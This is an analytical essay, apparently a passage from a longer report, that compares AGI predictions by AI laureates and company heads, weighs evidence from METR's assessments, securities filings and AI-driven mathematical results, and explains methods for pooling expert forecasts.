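The same reasoning applies to code. Anthropic reported in its filing that its average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. That is not a reason to expect AGI 45 times sooner, and Amodei's prediction about code would have been a poor guide to the speed of research even if it had come true on time.

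If a doubling lasted, someone who expected AGI in ten years at the old pace would now expect it in five, or in 3.3 to 7.7 years across METR's range. This assumes that AGI requires only progress on well-specified tasks, which sceptics about scaling deny. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. But it also found no serious bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident in this finding, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the project.

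Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic could remove anything it considered confidential, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it free access to their models. It has criticised Anthropic before, finding in a May 2026 review that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion (METR, 2026).

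According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates" the acceleration of its AI development. This suggests that companies don't always exaggerate their progress. It doesn't prove that Anthropic is modest, because a company has reasons to make its progress look slower in a risk report and faster in a talk to investors.

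### Money, recruitment and regulation

In 2026 three of the companies in this dispute were selling shares to the public or preparing to. SpaceX raised $75 billion about five months before Anthropic's offering, and OpenAI filed for its own on 8 June, according to PitchBook (2026). Anthropic's seven founders each planned to sell 3,378,378 shares, worth about $250 million at an assumed price of $74 a share. They were apparently the only existing owners selling, because Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists 23,648,646 shares for sale by existing owners, exactly seven times that number. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares eventually, which reduces their personal financial interest but not the company's.

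Anthropic needs investors to expect rapid progress. Its spending commitments are about 27 times the $33.2 billion of revenue it earned in the first nine months of 2026, and it can hardly pay for them unless its models keep getting more useful. The commitments could also be a sign of sincerity, because Anthropic would lose no money over a wrong forecast in a podcast interview but can't cancel most of its cloud contracts. But several of the suppliers, including Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent company, are also investors in Anthropic, so people on both sides of the contracts gain when its shares rise.

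Recruitment also gives company heads a reason to predict AGI soon. The researchers they compete for could earn a great deal at any of these companies, and a chance to build AGI within two years is a better reason to join than a chance to improve a product. But these researchers would notice if their employer's public claims bore no relation to the models they work on, which probably limits how far a company head can exaggerate.

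Regulation could push forecasts in either direction, because warnings that AGI is near may lead to rules that cost the companies money, or to rules that large companies can afford and small rivals can't. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes a public argument on this point between Amodei and one of his critics, Nathan Calvin. Amodei listed decisions that had lost his company money or influence, such as supporting a California safety law, delaying the Mythos model and refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies. Calvin pointed to others that had served it, including a draft federal law that would have overridden parts of state law. Amodei conceded that one could suggest an ulterior motive for every item on his list.

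Selection may matter more than any of these incentives. Suppose that in 2010 only 5% of AI researchers thought AGI likely by 2030, and only they were willing to stake their careers on starting a company to build it. All the heads of such companies would then sincerely predict AGI by about 2030, whether the 5% were right or wrong. Their agreement would be no evidence about the date, because nobody who disagreed would have started such a company. Selection would also help explain why they expect AGI so much earlier than the LEAP experts do, and even earlier than that panel's industry employees, who joined existing companies and didn't need to be as sure.

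Today's company heads, like the three laureates who backed neural networks early, are the people whose bet on a method succeeded. That success is better evidence that they can judge methods than that they can predict dates.

### Interviews and securities filings

A company must file a registration statement, called a Form S-1, before it sells shares to the American public. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue over a false or misleading statement of material fact in the filing without proving that the company meant to deceive them. US law protects many corporate forecasts from such suits, but not those made in a company's first sale of shares. The Supreme Court decided in 2015, in a case against Omnicare, that a sincere opinion can also create liability if the filing misleads investors by leaving out facts about the opinion's basis.

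A forecast in an S-1 is therefore more likely to have some basis than a remark in an interview, where "soon" and "AGI" can mean almost anything. But nobody certifies that the forecast is accurate. The cover of Anthropic's filing states that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, has not judged the document's accuracy. The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* explains that the SEC's staff may still ask a company to support its claims before the sale.

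In the filing, Anthropic forecasts models that closely match Amodei's definition of powerful AI. They would exceed top human experts, use every interface available to a person working remotely, and control laboratory equipment and robots. According to Engadget's *Anthropic files to go public*, the company expects such models to "become widely available within a few years". This is vaguer, and probably later, than the late 2026 or early 2027 that Anthropic gave the White House. Part of the difference is that a model may become widely available a year or more after it first exists. Lawyers also seem to have influenced the forecast.

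The filing is more exact about acceleration. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of AI progress, whether that doubling is observed or expected. In early November, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic amended the filing again to say that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It added that the decision did not rest on what it had observed from its current models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that a document released with Mythos 5.2 on 9 November had judged, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. The statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's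 future research.

Anthropic has told investors, in a document that exposes it to lawsuits, that it expects AI to at least double the pace of progress. That statement is better evidence of what its leaders believe than any interview, but it is still a forecast, and it gives no date for AGI.

Liability also distorts filings. Investors who lose money can sue over a risk the company didn't disclose, but seldom over one it overstated, so lawyers tend to include every danger they can think of. Anthropic's S-1 lists 88 risk factors over 93 pages, one of which is that its technology could pose existential risks to humanity. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies share offerings, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists of risks are common in such documents. But in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, Wang and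 Soni (2026) counted about 80 pages of risk factors in an earlier version of Anthropic's filing and 38 in SpaceX's prospectus, although SpaceX develops AI too.

The filing presents acceleration as both a selling point and a risk. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz interprets the core of the business plan as having AI build better AI, and says the company warns that it could lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. An investor therefore can't easily tell whether the threshold announcement was meant to convey a danger or a competitive advantage.

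### How much hype explains

People often say that the heads of AI companies predict early AGI because it attracts money, whatever they believe. If that were their only reason, we would expect them to predict earlier dates when they have shares to sell, to be more cautious in private than in public, and to play down anything that might frighten customers or regulators.

Some of these predictions are consistent with self-interest. About two months after OpenAI filed to sell shares, Altman promised AGI within the year. Amodei gave firmer dates in public than his company later gave in its S-1. Musk has replaced each missed date with a new one a year or two ahead, as one would expect from someone who wants attention and doesn't mind being wrong later.

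Financial interest does not easily explain some of their early statements. Legg says he has held his forecast since 2009, the year before he co-founded DeepMind, when few investors were interested in AGI and talking about it could damage a researcher's reputation. Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was founded, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival and that it was careless to assume it was far off. He gave no date, so the post shows early concern rather than an early forecast. Amodei says he argued in an internal document in 2017, when OpenAI was still a non-profit, that computing power and data matter more than clever techniques. That is his own recollection, but it is consistent with his work on OpenAI's first large models in the following years.

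The warnings from company heads don't fit the hype theory well either. In Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* in 2025, Amodei called himself "one of the most bullish" about how fast AI would improve. In the same months he predicted that it could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs, which is unlikely to please the public. In September 2026, weeks before the share sale, he called on the whole industry to slow down. Some critics reply that such warnings are also advertising, because a dangerous product must be a powerful one. That may be true of some warnings. But if both promises and warnings count as hype, the theory fits anything a company head could say and no longer helps us judge their forecasts.

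Actions that risk hurting a company's business are a better test of its leaders' beliefs than their words, and Anthropic's record is mixed. It released a new model ten days after Amodei's essay on slowing down. In late November it announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones, although Amodei himself recommended 60 to 90. It also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Doing so in the month of its stock market debut suggests that Anthropic cares about more than its share price, but it might have done much more if it were certain of the danger.

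Hype seems to explain the timing and wording of these predictions better than it explains the beliefs behind them. But sincere predictions can still be wrong. In 2020, Musk wrongly predicted that AI would be vastly smarter than people within five years. He probably meant what he said, since he had left OpenAI's board, would not start xAI for another three years, and had no AGI company to promote.

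## How the two groups' claims about scaling fare against recent results

Laureates and company heads sometimes seem to contradict each other about scaling when they are discussing different claims. "Scaling leads to AGI" can mean at least three things:

- The text claim: larger models trained to predict text will become AGI.
- The computing claim: more computing power for the same family of models will be enough, if developers also spend it on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and on longer reasoning.
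- The programme claim: the research that AI companies are doing now will lead to AGI, with further ideas added along the way.

Anyone who accepts the text claim has to accept the other two, and anyone who rejects the programme claim has to reject the other two. The table shows where each person seems to stand. Several entries are inferences, because few of these people have directly addressed all three claims.

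| Person | Text claim | Computing claim | Programme claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Unclear | Probably yes | Yes |
| Bengio | Probably no | Unclear | Probably yes |
| LeCun | No | No | No, while it centres on language models |
| Sutton | No | No | No, while it starts from human text |
| Brockman | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Amodei | Unclear | Probably yes | Yes |
| Altman | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
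| Hassabis | Probably no | Probably no | Yes |
| Sutskever | No | No | Only with a better way of learning |

Brockman was probably making the computing claim when he said text models are "going to go to AGI", though the remark sounds like the text claim. In the same interview, quoted by R&D World, he described models that try out ideas and learn from their own mistakes after the text stage. He also expects the first AGI to be "jagged", meaning superhuman at many tasks but still poor at some basic ones. Legg and Musk are missing from the table because their best-known predictions are about dates rather than methods.

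Nobody in the table clearly defends the text claim, so much of the public argument is against a position that few of these people hold. They disagree about the computing claim, but the disagreement doesn't follow the division between the two groups. Sutskever, who helped build OpenAI, agrees with LeCun and Sutton, while Hinton is closer to Brockman and Amodei. The AAAI's 76% is also relevant to the computing claim, which is the closest match to its question about "current AI approaches".

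### How AI solved the mathematical problems

The strongest new evidence comes from mathematics. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought the largest possible number grew barely faster than n. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for some fixed δ above zero, and the mathematician Will Sawin has since shown that δ can be 0.014. OpenAI (2026) says this was a general-purpose reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before it answers, and that the company had not trained it specifically for mathematics or given it software to search through proof strategies.

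The Navier–Stokes result took a far more elaborate setup, which OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes. Staff asked some groups of agents to prove that fluid motion always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Nearly 100 of them first spent about 50 hours solving a related problem about fluids without friction. Staff then moved agents over from other problems, showed them that solution, and used the coding tool Codex to pass the best ideas between groups. The successful group had about 10,000 agents. The work on Navier–Stokes produced about 130 billion tokens. If that group wrote them all, each agent averaged about 13 million, roughly as much text as a hundred novels.

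OpenAI's agents built on a general strategy that Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces to two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had made the equations break down by combining infinitely many well-behaved solutions, but their construction needed an outside force that was not smooth enough to meet the prize's conditions. The agents found a version with a smooth force. A researcher at OpenAI estimated that the computing cost several million dollars.

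A person also helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns a function that describes how the prime numbers are distributed. In August 2026 an unreleased version of Claude failed to prove it but made progress on a related problem, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, succeeded with Claude's help. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that Alpöge chose the approach and Claude supplied key steps, some of which he doesn't yet fully understand. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* adds that two independent groups of Lean specialists confirmed it the next day.

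These results don't support the text claim, because the systems did much more than learn to predict text. They do support the computing claim in mathematics, where companies can use computing power to generate attempts and a checker to reject the bad ones. TechSpot adds that a clear pass or fail also lets a model learn from its attempts during training, which creative work rarely allows. OpenAI hasn't published the Navier–Stokes model's size or training method, so outsiders can't tell how much of the success came from a larger model, better training or the number of agents.

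### Scale or added methods

Sceptics reply that the gains came from methods added to language models, not from scale. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has argued against scaling for years, said in an October 2025 speech that scaling laws are only observations, like Moore's Law, the trend towards denser computer chips, and that such trends end. He had predicted that OpenAI's GPT-5 would disappoint, and many users were disappointed. But within a year of that speech, OpenAI's models disproved Erdős's conjecture and solved Navier–Stokes.

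Sutton has publicly thanked Marcus for pointing out the limits of language models, but the two want nearly opposite remedies. Marcus favours hybrid systems with different parts for different mental tasks, while Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" warns researchers against building in their own ideas of how thinking works. Their agreement about what won't work is weaker support for either alternative than agreement on a remedy would be.

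*The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* gives the sceptics some support, because it attributes the recent speed-up to a breakthrough in training that taught models to reason step by step and to make good use of more computing power while doing so. But the second effect makes it hard to separate the contribution of method from that of scale. Similarly, Brockman says that a model that has learned more from text makes fewer mistakes when it starts learning by trial and error, so that stage goes faster.

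METR's investigation of Anthropic is better evidence for the sceptics. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the reason the company's progress had doubled in speed. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted. If computing power contributes no more than it did before the doubling, it accounts for at most half of the current progress. But the AI models that now help with the research are products of earlier scaling. And the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs, according to the writer Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026).

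Optimists can answer that sceptics aren't making a testable prediction if they would say "scaling isn't enough" after a failure and "that wasn't scaling" after a success. LeCun's claim that text alone will never produce human-level AI is now very hard to refute, because no leading company relies on text alone.

Some doubts about scaling came with predictions, and results in 2026 went against them. Sceptics on the LEAP panel had said that solving a Millennium Prize problem would require "entirely new architectures", yet as far as outsiders know, the models that solved two of them belong to the same family as earlier models. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Superforecasters gave only a 10% chance that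 any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

The sceptics can still question how original the models are. OpenAI's model proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis in October, and the mathematician Jonathan Keating found that it used many ideas people had already toyed with. This suggests that combining known ideas can achieve more than many sceptics expected. The proof doesn't show whether a model can invent a new field of mathematics, or do equally well where nobody can check the answer.

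The programme claim has the same weakness as the sceptics' most flexible claims. Transformer reports that in early 2025 Google DeepMind announced plans for large models that simulate the world. If one of these models led to AGI, Hassabis could say his company's programme had worked, and LeCun could say world models had been the missing piece.

Both sides could avoid this by saying in advance which results would change their minds. Sarma and colleagues suggest that people who expect AGI late should revise their assumptions when AI can complete several-week software projects on its own. Believers in the computing claim could fairly be expected to revise theirs if computing power grows fast for several years but AI improves little at work that can't be checked automatically.

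### Time horizons and ordinary work

METR's time horizons cover a wider range of tasks than mathematics, though most involve software. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced the measure, found that the length of tasks leading models complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the more recent doubling time at four months. The horizon grows 3.3-fold a year at the older rate and 8-fold at the newer one. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached about 16 hours in spring 2026. Naam puts its horizon at 80% success at only 4 hours, compared with the 3.1 hours METR published in May.

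The paper attributes the improvement mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, which LeCun assumed were impossible in his argument about long answers. The trend is weaker evidence on whether computing power alone produced the improvement.

The trend in time horizons is better established than their length in hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend allowing for errors in the times people take on the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 16 hours could be anywhere from about 7 to 37. Such an error is possible because most of the times for long tasks are estimates. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that it had timed people on only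 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same difficulty, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes recent gains more impressive than some earlier ones, but it also makes a straight line on the chart a less reliable guide to the future.

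METR has since tried to measure work that is harder to grade. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, reports its latest results. The new tests included much longer tasks and some that require judgement. When models had to design new tests of AI, METR's staff didn't find any of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving, though, and Newsroom America reports that Claude Opus 5.5 is now "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while the models of a year ago were clearly below it.

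Naam finds an even larger gap between tests and ordinary work. On real tasks inside AI companies, models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmark scores are about nine and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long. METR timed generally skilled people, and a specialist who knows the problem might be up to ten times faster, but adjusting for that would still leave the estimates three or four times too long. The OpenAI figure is also uncertain because Naam raised it to allow for unclear tasks and faulty tools.

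Naam adds that the horizon on OpenAI's real tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart had implied. This record covers only four months at one company, but if the difference persists, company heads who use test results to estimate how far away AGI is will tend to give dates that are too early, even if they are right about the tests.

AI also remains weak at robotics and at learning on the job. Transformer points out that language models still can't drive a car, and that the system that drives a Waymo can't write an article. This hardly matters if AGI is defined to cover only office work, but LeCun and Sutton think it reveals a general weakness in how the models learn.

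Even the Navier–Stokes agents didn't learn permanently from their work as a person would. They passed findings to one another in 2.7 million messages, which helped them during the project, and their underlying model improved when OpenAI replaced it with a version trained further. Supporters of the computing claim could reply that frequent retraining and good notes may be enough, but nobody has yet shown that this works for a job that lasts years.

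### Laureates and company heads side by side

The table below includes only claims that laureates or company heads made in 2010 or later about what AI can do or how people use it. Each claim must have a deadline or describe something that AI clearly can or can't do. An earliest possible date doesn't count as a deadline. "Too early" means that the person expected something to happen sooner than it did, and "too late" means that they expected it to happen later than it did.

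| Who and when | Claim | Due | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Laureates** | | | |
| Hinton, 2016 | AI outperforms radiologists | 2021, or 2026 at the latest | Too early |
| LeCun, 2022 | Text models never learn what happens to an object on a pushed table | Never | Too late: they could by 2023 |
| LeCun, 2025 | Nobody sensible builds AI around a language model | January 2030 | Open |
| Bengio, 2023 | Human-level AI, with 90% confidence | 2028–2043 | Open |
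| Hinton, 2026 | AI surpasses the best mathematicians | 2036 | Open |
| Sutton, 2010s | 50% chance of human-level AI | 2040 | Open |
| **Company heads** | | | |
| Musk, 2019–2024 | Four claims about robotaxis and AI smarter than people | 2020–2026 | All too early |
| Amodei, 2023 | A model seems well educated in an hour's conversation | 2025–2026 | Right |
| Hassabis, January 2025 | AI solves a Millennium Prize problem | First half of 2026 | About two months too early |
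| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Too early |
| Altman, 2025 | Automated research intern | September 2026 | No agreed test |
| Altman, 2026 | A system he considers AGI | December 2026 | Open |
| Legg, 2011 | 50% chance of human-level AI | 2028 | Open |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AGI | 2028–2029 | Open |

The company heads' clear mistakes were all in expecting progress too soon. Among the laureates, Hinton made one mistake of this kind and LeCun made one in the opposite direction, so only LeCun's supports the popular contrast between hasty executives and overcautious scientists. The subject of a prediction may matter more than which group made it. Hinton, Musk and Amodei expected change too soon in radiology, driving and the software industry, where new technology has to fit into existing work. LeCun expected progress too late on something that a model could do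 by itself on a screen.

A different rule for which predictions to include in the table could easily reverse the impression. Without Musk, the company heads have one clear miss, one success and one near miss, which looks better than the laureates' record. But Amodei and Hassabis said only that their successful predictions "might" come true, so excluding hedged claims would leave the company heads with only misses. If the table went back to the 1950s, Herbert Simon's forecasts would make the laureates look as hasty as Musk.

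Requiring a deadline also hurts the sceptics. LeCun's doubt that language models would soon reach human level has held up so far, but he gets no credit for it because he set no date. Without that requirement, he would get credit for this doubt, but his failed argument about long answers would also count against him.

The table has nine settled claims, counting Hassabis's near miss, and they come from only five people. All five of the company heads' clear misses were too early. If errors were equally likely in either direction, the chance of that would be 1 in 32. But four of the five are Musk's, and if those four count as one, the chance is 1 in 4. The outcomes of the claims are also related, because the rapid improvement of language models helped Amodei and Hassabis and hurt LeCun. Even if the correlation between them were only 0.3, the nine claims would provide only as much evidence as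 about 2.6 independent ones.

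## Ways of combining the groups into one forecast

Too few predictions by the laureates or the company heads have been settled to show which group forecasts better. Anyone who needs a single probability for AGI by a certain year has to combine forecasts from groups whose reliability is largely unknown. Most published reviews combine them by judgement and give no weights. Statisticians have formulas for combining forecasts and one method for deriving the weights from test questions.

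### How published reviews weigh the experts

80,000 Hours gave some weight to all five groups but did not combine their forecasts into a single number. It concluded that experts consider AGI before 2030 a realistic possibility, though many expect it to take much longer. It thinks none of the forecasts is especially reliable and prefers to reason from the evidence about AI progress. It still thinks the experts' disagreement matters, and gives the example of an aeroplane that 30% of experts expect to explode and 70% do not. Passengers should treat that danger as serious. The example is a good argument for precautions, but it doesn't give a probability for AGI.

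A stricter rule is to side with the majority of surveyed experts. Its supporters point to the 76% of respondents to the AAAI's survey who doubted that scaling would lead to AGI, and to the late dates that AI researchers and superforecasters give for AGI. They ask why anyone who trusts experts should prefer the minority who expect AGI soon. The rule stops people from picking the experts they already agree with, but it ignores how sure each expert is. If three experts give AGI by 2040 a 45%, 45% and 95% chance, the majority thinks it less likely than not, although the average of all three is about 62%.

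In *AI Timelines* (2021), Karnofsky combined different methods as well as different people's views to forecast "transformative AI", meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. The table shows his three numerical sources and his own conclusion.

| Source | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | 20% | 50% | 70% |
| Cost of training a model as big as a human brain | Over 10% | 50% by 2055 | 80% |
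| Years and resources already spent on AI without success | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Karnofsky's own estimate | Over 10% | About 50% | About 67% |

A simple average of the three sources is about 38% or slightly more for 2060, and 57% for 2100. Karnofsky's estimates are about ten points higher because he gave the third source less weight. He used it mainly to check whether a high probability was reasonable at all, not as a rival forecast. That is defensible, but readers who see only his conclusion won't know how much it depends on this choice.

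*Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, an outside check of the essay, found his probabilities reasonable given the reports he used, but it could not show that the reports were right. Many came from Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky helped to run at the time, so his sources were less independent of one another than their different methods suggest.

Sarma and colleagues doubt that averaging is the best use of the forecasts. They see no empirical basis for weighing AI researchers' knowledge of the field against superforecasters' skill at forecasting. Instead they sort the experts by their theories of progress:

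- **Scaling maximalists** expect current methods to produce AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s.
- **Paradigm shift advocates** think AGI needs new ideas, and expect it in the 2030s or 2040s, or in the 2050s or later if they are more sceptical.
- **Economic sceptics** may expect AGI early, but think it will transform the economy only in the 2040s or later.

A government would then test its plans against each of these futures, as military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is. This avoids false precision, but a government with a limited budget still has to decide how much to spend preparing for each one, and that decision implies at least a rough probability.

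Sarma and colleagues also want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose future they predict. One of their examples is FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark used in the AI Digest's survey. OpenAI paid for its development and had access to most of the problems and solutions, but the mathematicians who wrote problems for it learned this only when OpenAI announced a new model's results. Full independence is hard to achieve even for RAND, which used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to write most of the text of its review. Researchers directed the models, checked and revised the text, and noticed no consistent bias in the models' errors.

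### Pooling formulas

The simplest formula, the linear pool, is a weighted average of the groups' probabilities:

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities and w₁ to wₙ are the weights, which add up to 1. The main alternative averages log-odds, the natural logarithms of the odds, and converts the result back into a probability:

L = w₁ ln(p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)) + … + wₙ ln(pₙ ÷ (1 − pₙ))

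P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−L))

Suppose a sceptical group gives AGI a 20% chance by 2040, a middle group gives it 60% and an optimistic group gives it 95%.

| Groups and weights (illustrative) | Linear pool | Average of log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| All three, equal weights | 58% | 66% |
| Sceptics 0.6, middle 0.3, optimists 0.1 | 40% | 40% |
| Sceptics 0.1, middle 0.3, optimists 0.6 | 77% | 85% |
| Sceptics and middle only, equal weights | 40% | 38% |
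| Middle and optimists only, equal weights | 78% | 84% |

The choice of which experts to include affects the forecast more than the choice of formula. Changing the formula moves the forecast by about eight points at most, while leaving out the sceptics instead of the optimists moves it by 38 points with the linear pool and by 46 with log-odds.

The choice of formula matters more when one group is nearly certain. If the optimists said 99% instead of 95%, the equally weighted linear pool would rise by only about one point, to 60%, but the average of log-odds would rise by 11 points, to 77%. If a group said 100%, the log-odds average would be 100% whatever the others thought. Anyone who suspects that company heads exaggerate their confidence can limit the effect by using the linear pool, or by capping extreme probabilities before averaging the log-odds.

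Averaging log-odds has a technical advantage, which statisticians call being externally Bayesian. If new evidence doubles everyone's odds, the three groups' combined forecast rises from 66% to 79%, whether each group updates before the averaging or the forecaster updates the average afterwards. With the linear pool, the result depends on the order of these steps. It is 69% if the groups update first and 74% if the forecaster updates the average afterwards.

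Neither formula should be applied to dates. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) explain why in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*. If one expert is 90% sure that AGI will arrive between 2028 and 2032, and another is 90% sure it will arrive between 2062 and 2090, averaging the ends of their ranges gives 2045 to 2061, years in which both think AGI is unlikely to arrive. Averaging their probability curves, as AI Impacts does, avoids this problem.

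The same problem arises with single best guesses. In a study that Cooke and colleagues describe, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. Their median estimates averaged 533. When the analysts instead pooled the experts' whole probability distributions, the median was close to the true number, 200.

### Cooke's classical model

The formulas don't specify how to set the weights. In 1988, the mathematician Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed a method, now known as the classical model, that weights experts by how well they answer test questions. Colson and Cooke (2018) describe its four steps in *Expert Elicitation*.

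1. **Test questions.** The experts answer the questions of interest and usually about ten others from their own field, whose answers the analysts know or will soon learn. For each quantity they give a median, a low value that they think has a 5% chance of being too high, and a high value that they think has a 5% chance of being too low.
2. **Calibration score.** The three values divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.
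3. **Information score.** This rewards narrow ranges. An expert who puts a proportion between 0.05 and 0.10 is more informative than one who puts it between 0.03 and 0.90.
4. **Weights.** The analysts multiply the two scores, give no weight to experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff, and scale the remaining products so that they add up to 1. They choose the cutoff that gives the combined forecast the best score.

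For N test questions, the calibration score is

C = probability that χ² ≥ 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ ÷ pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the expected share of answers in each interval, sᵢ is the observed share, and χ² follows the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A simpler calculation gives a feel for the numbers. With ten questions, a perfectly calibrated expert has a 7% chance of seeing three or more answers fall outside the 90% ranges, a 1% chance of seeing four or more, and a 0.2% chance of seeing five or more.

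Calibration scores can differ by factors of thousands, while information scores within a study typically differ by a factor of about three. An expert who is often wrong therefore can't make up for it by giving very narrow ranges. Suppose one expert has a calibration score of 0.30 and an information score of 1, while another has scores of 0.003 and 3. Multiplying each expert's two scores gives 0.30 and 0.009, so if both pass the cutoff, the first gets 97% of the weight.

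Researchers used the model to estimate the damage that invasive species brought by ships had done to the Great Lakes. Nine experts answered 13 test questions on subjects such as the weight of fish caught commercially. All nine had strong professional qualifications, but their calibration scores ranged from 0.45 down to about one in a billion, and only two received any weight. The median damage estimates were still similar to those from weighting all nine equally. The main difference was that equal weights produced ranges about a third wider. If AGI forecasts behaved in the same way, better weights would affect our certainty more than the central date.

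Reputation is a poor substitute for the test questions when weighting experts. Colson and Cooke report that weighting experts by scientific citations can produce badly calibrated forecasts. In a review of six expert panels, the ratings experts received from each other matched their experience and publication records but not their performance. These findings count against giving Turing Award laureates extra weight for their award alone.

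### How well performance weights work

About three-quarters of the 530 experts in the studies that Cooke and colleagues reviewed had calibration scores below 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting a statistical hypothesis. Analysts can probably do better than weighting them all equally. But the weights have to work on questions that weren't used to set them, which is hard to check because the true answers to the questions of interest are rarely available.

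Researchers set the weights with about 80% of the test questions and check the combined forecast on the rest. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) found that weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally in 26 of 33 studies. By 2020 Cooke and colleagues had extended the count to 42 of 49. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of so many wins would be less than one in a million.

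The weighted forecasts' wins came from narrower ranges. On the held-back questions, their mean calibration score was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5, so the weighted forecasts gave up a little calibration for a large gain in information. That is a good trade for an engineer who needs a usable estimate, but less clearly good for forecasting AGI, where overconfidence is one of the main dangers.

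Performance weighting also improved point forecasts only modestly. Averaging experts' medians gave errors 1.46 times as large as using the median of the equally weighted pool, and 1.65 times as large as using the median of the performance-weighted pool. Most of the improvement therefore came from pooling whole distributions, which requires no test questions. The comparison used the same questions that had set the weights, so it probably overstates the benefit of performance weighting.

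Critics have disputed whether the advantage of performance weights is real. Robert Clemen, who first raised the doubt, removed one test question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested them on the question he had removed. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which chance could easily explain. Lin and Cheng (2009) used the same technique in *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model*. Colson and Cooke report that Lin and Cheng found no significant difference across 40 studies, after finding one across 28.

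Cooke replies that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and it lands heads and tails equally often. Weights based on how well each expert predicted the tosses would be equal, and the combined forecast would be 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert gets four times the second's weight. The new forecast gives tails only a 32% chance, and the analyst tests it on the removed tail. Removing a head causes the opposite error, so the method looks worse every time. The objection is sound and explains why the critics' tests might miss an advantage, but it doesn't show how large the advantage is.

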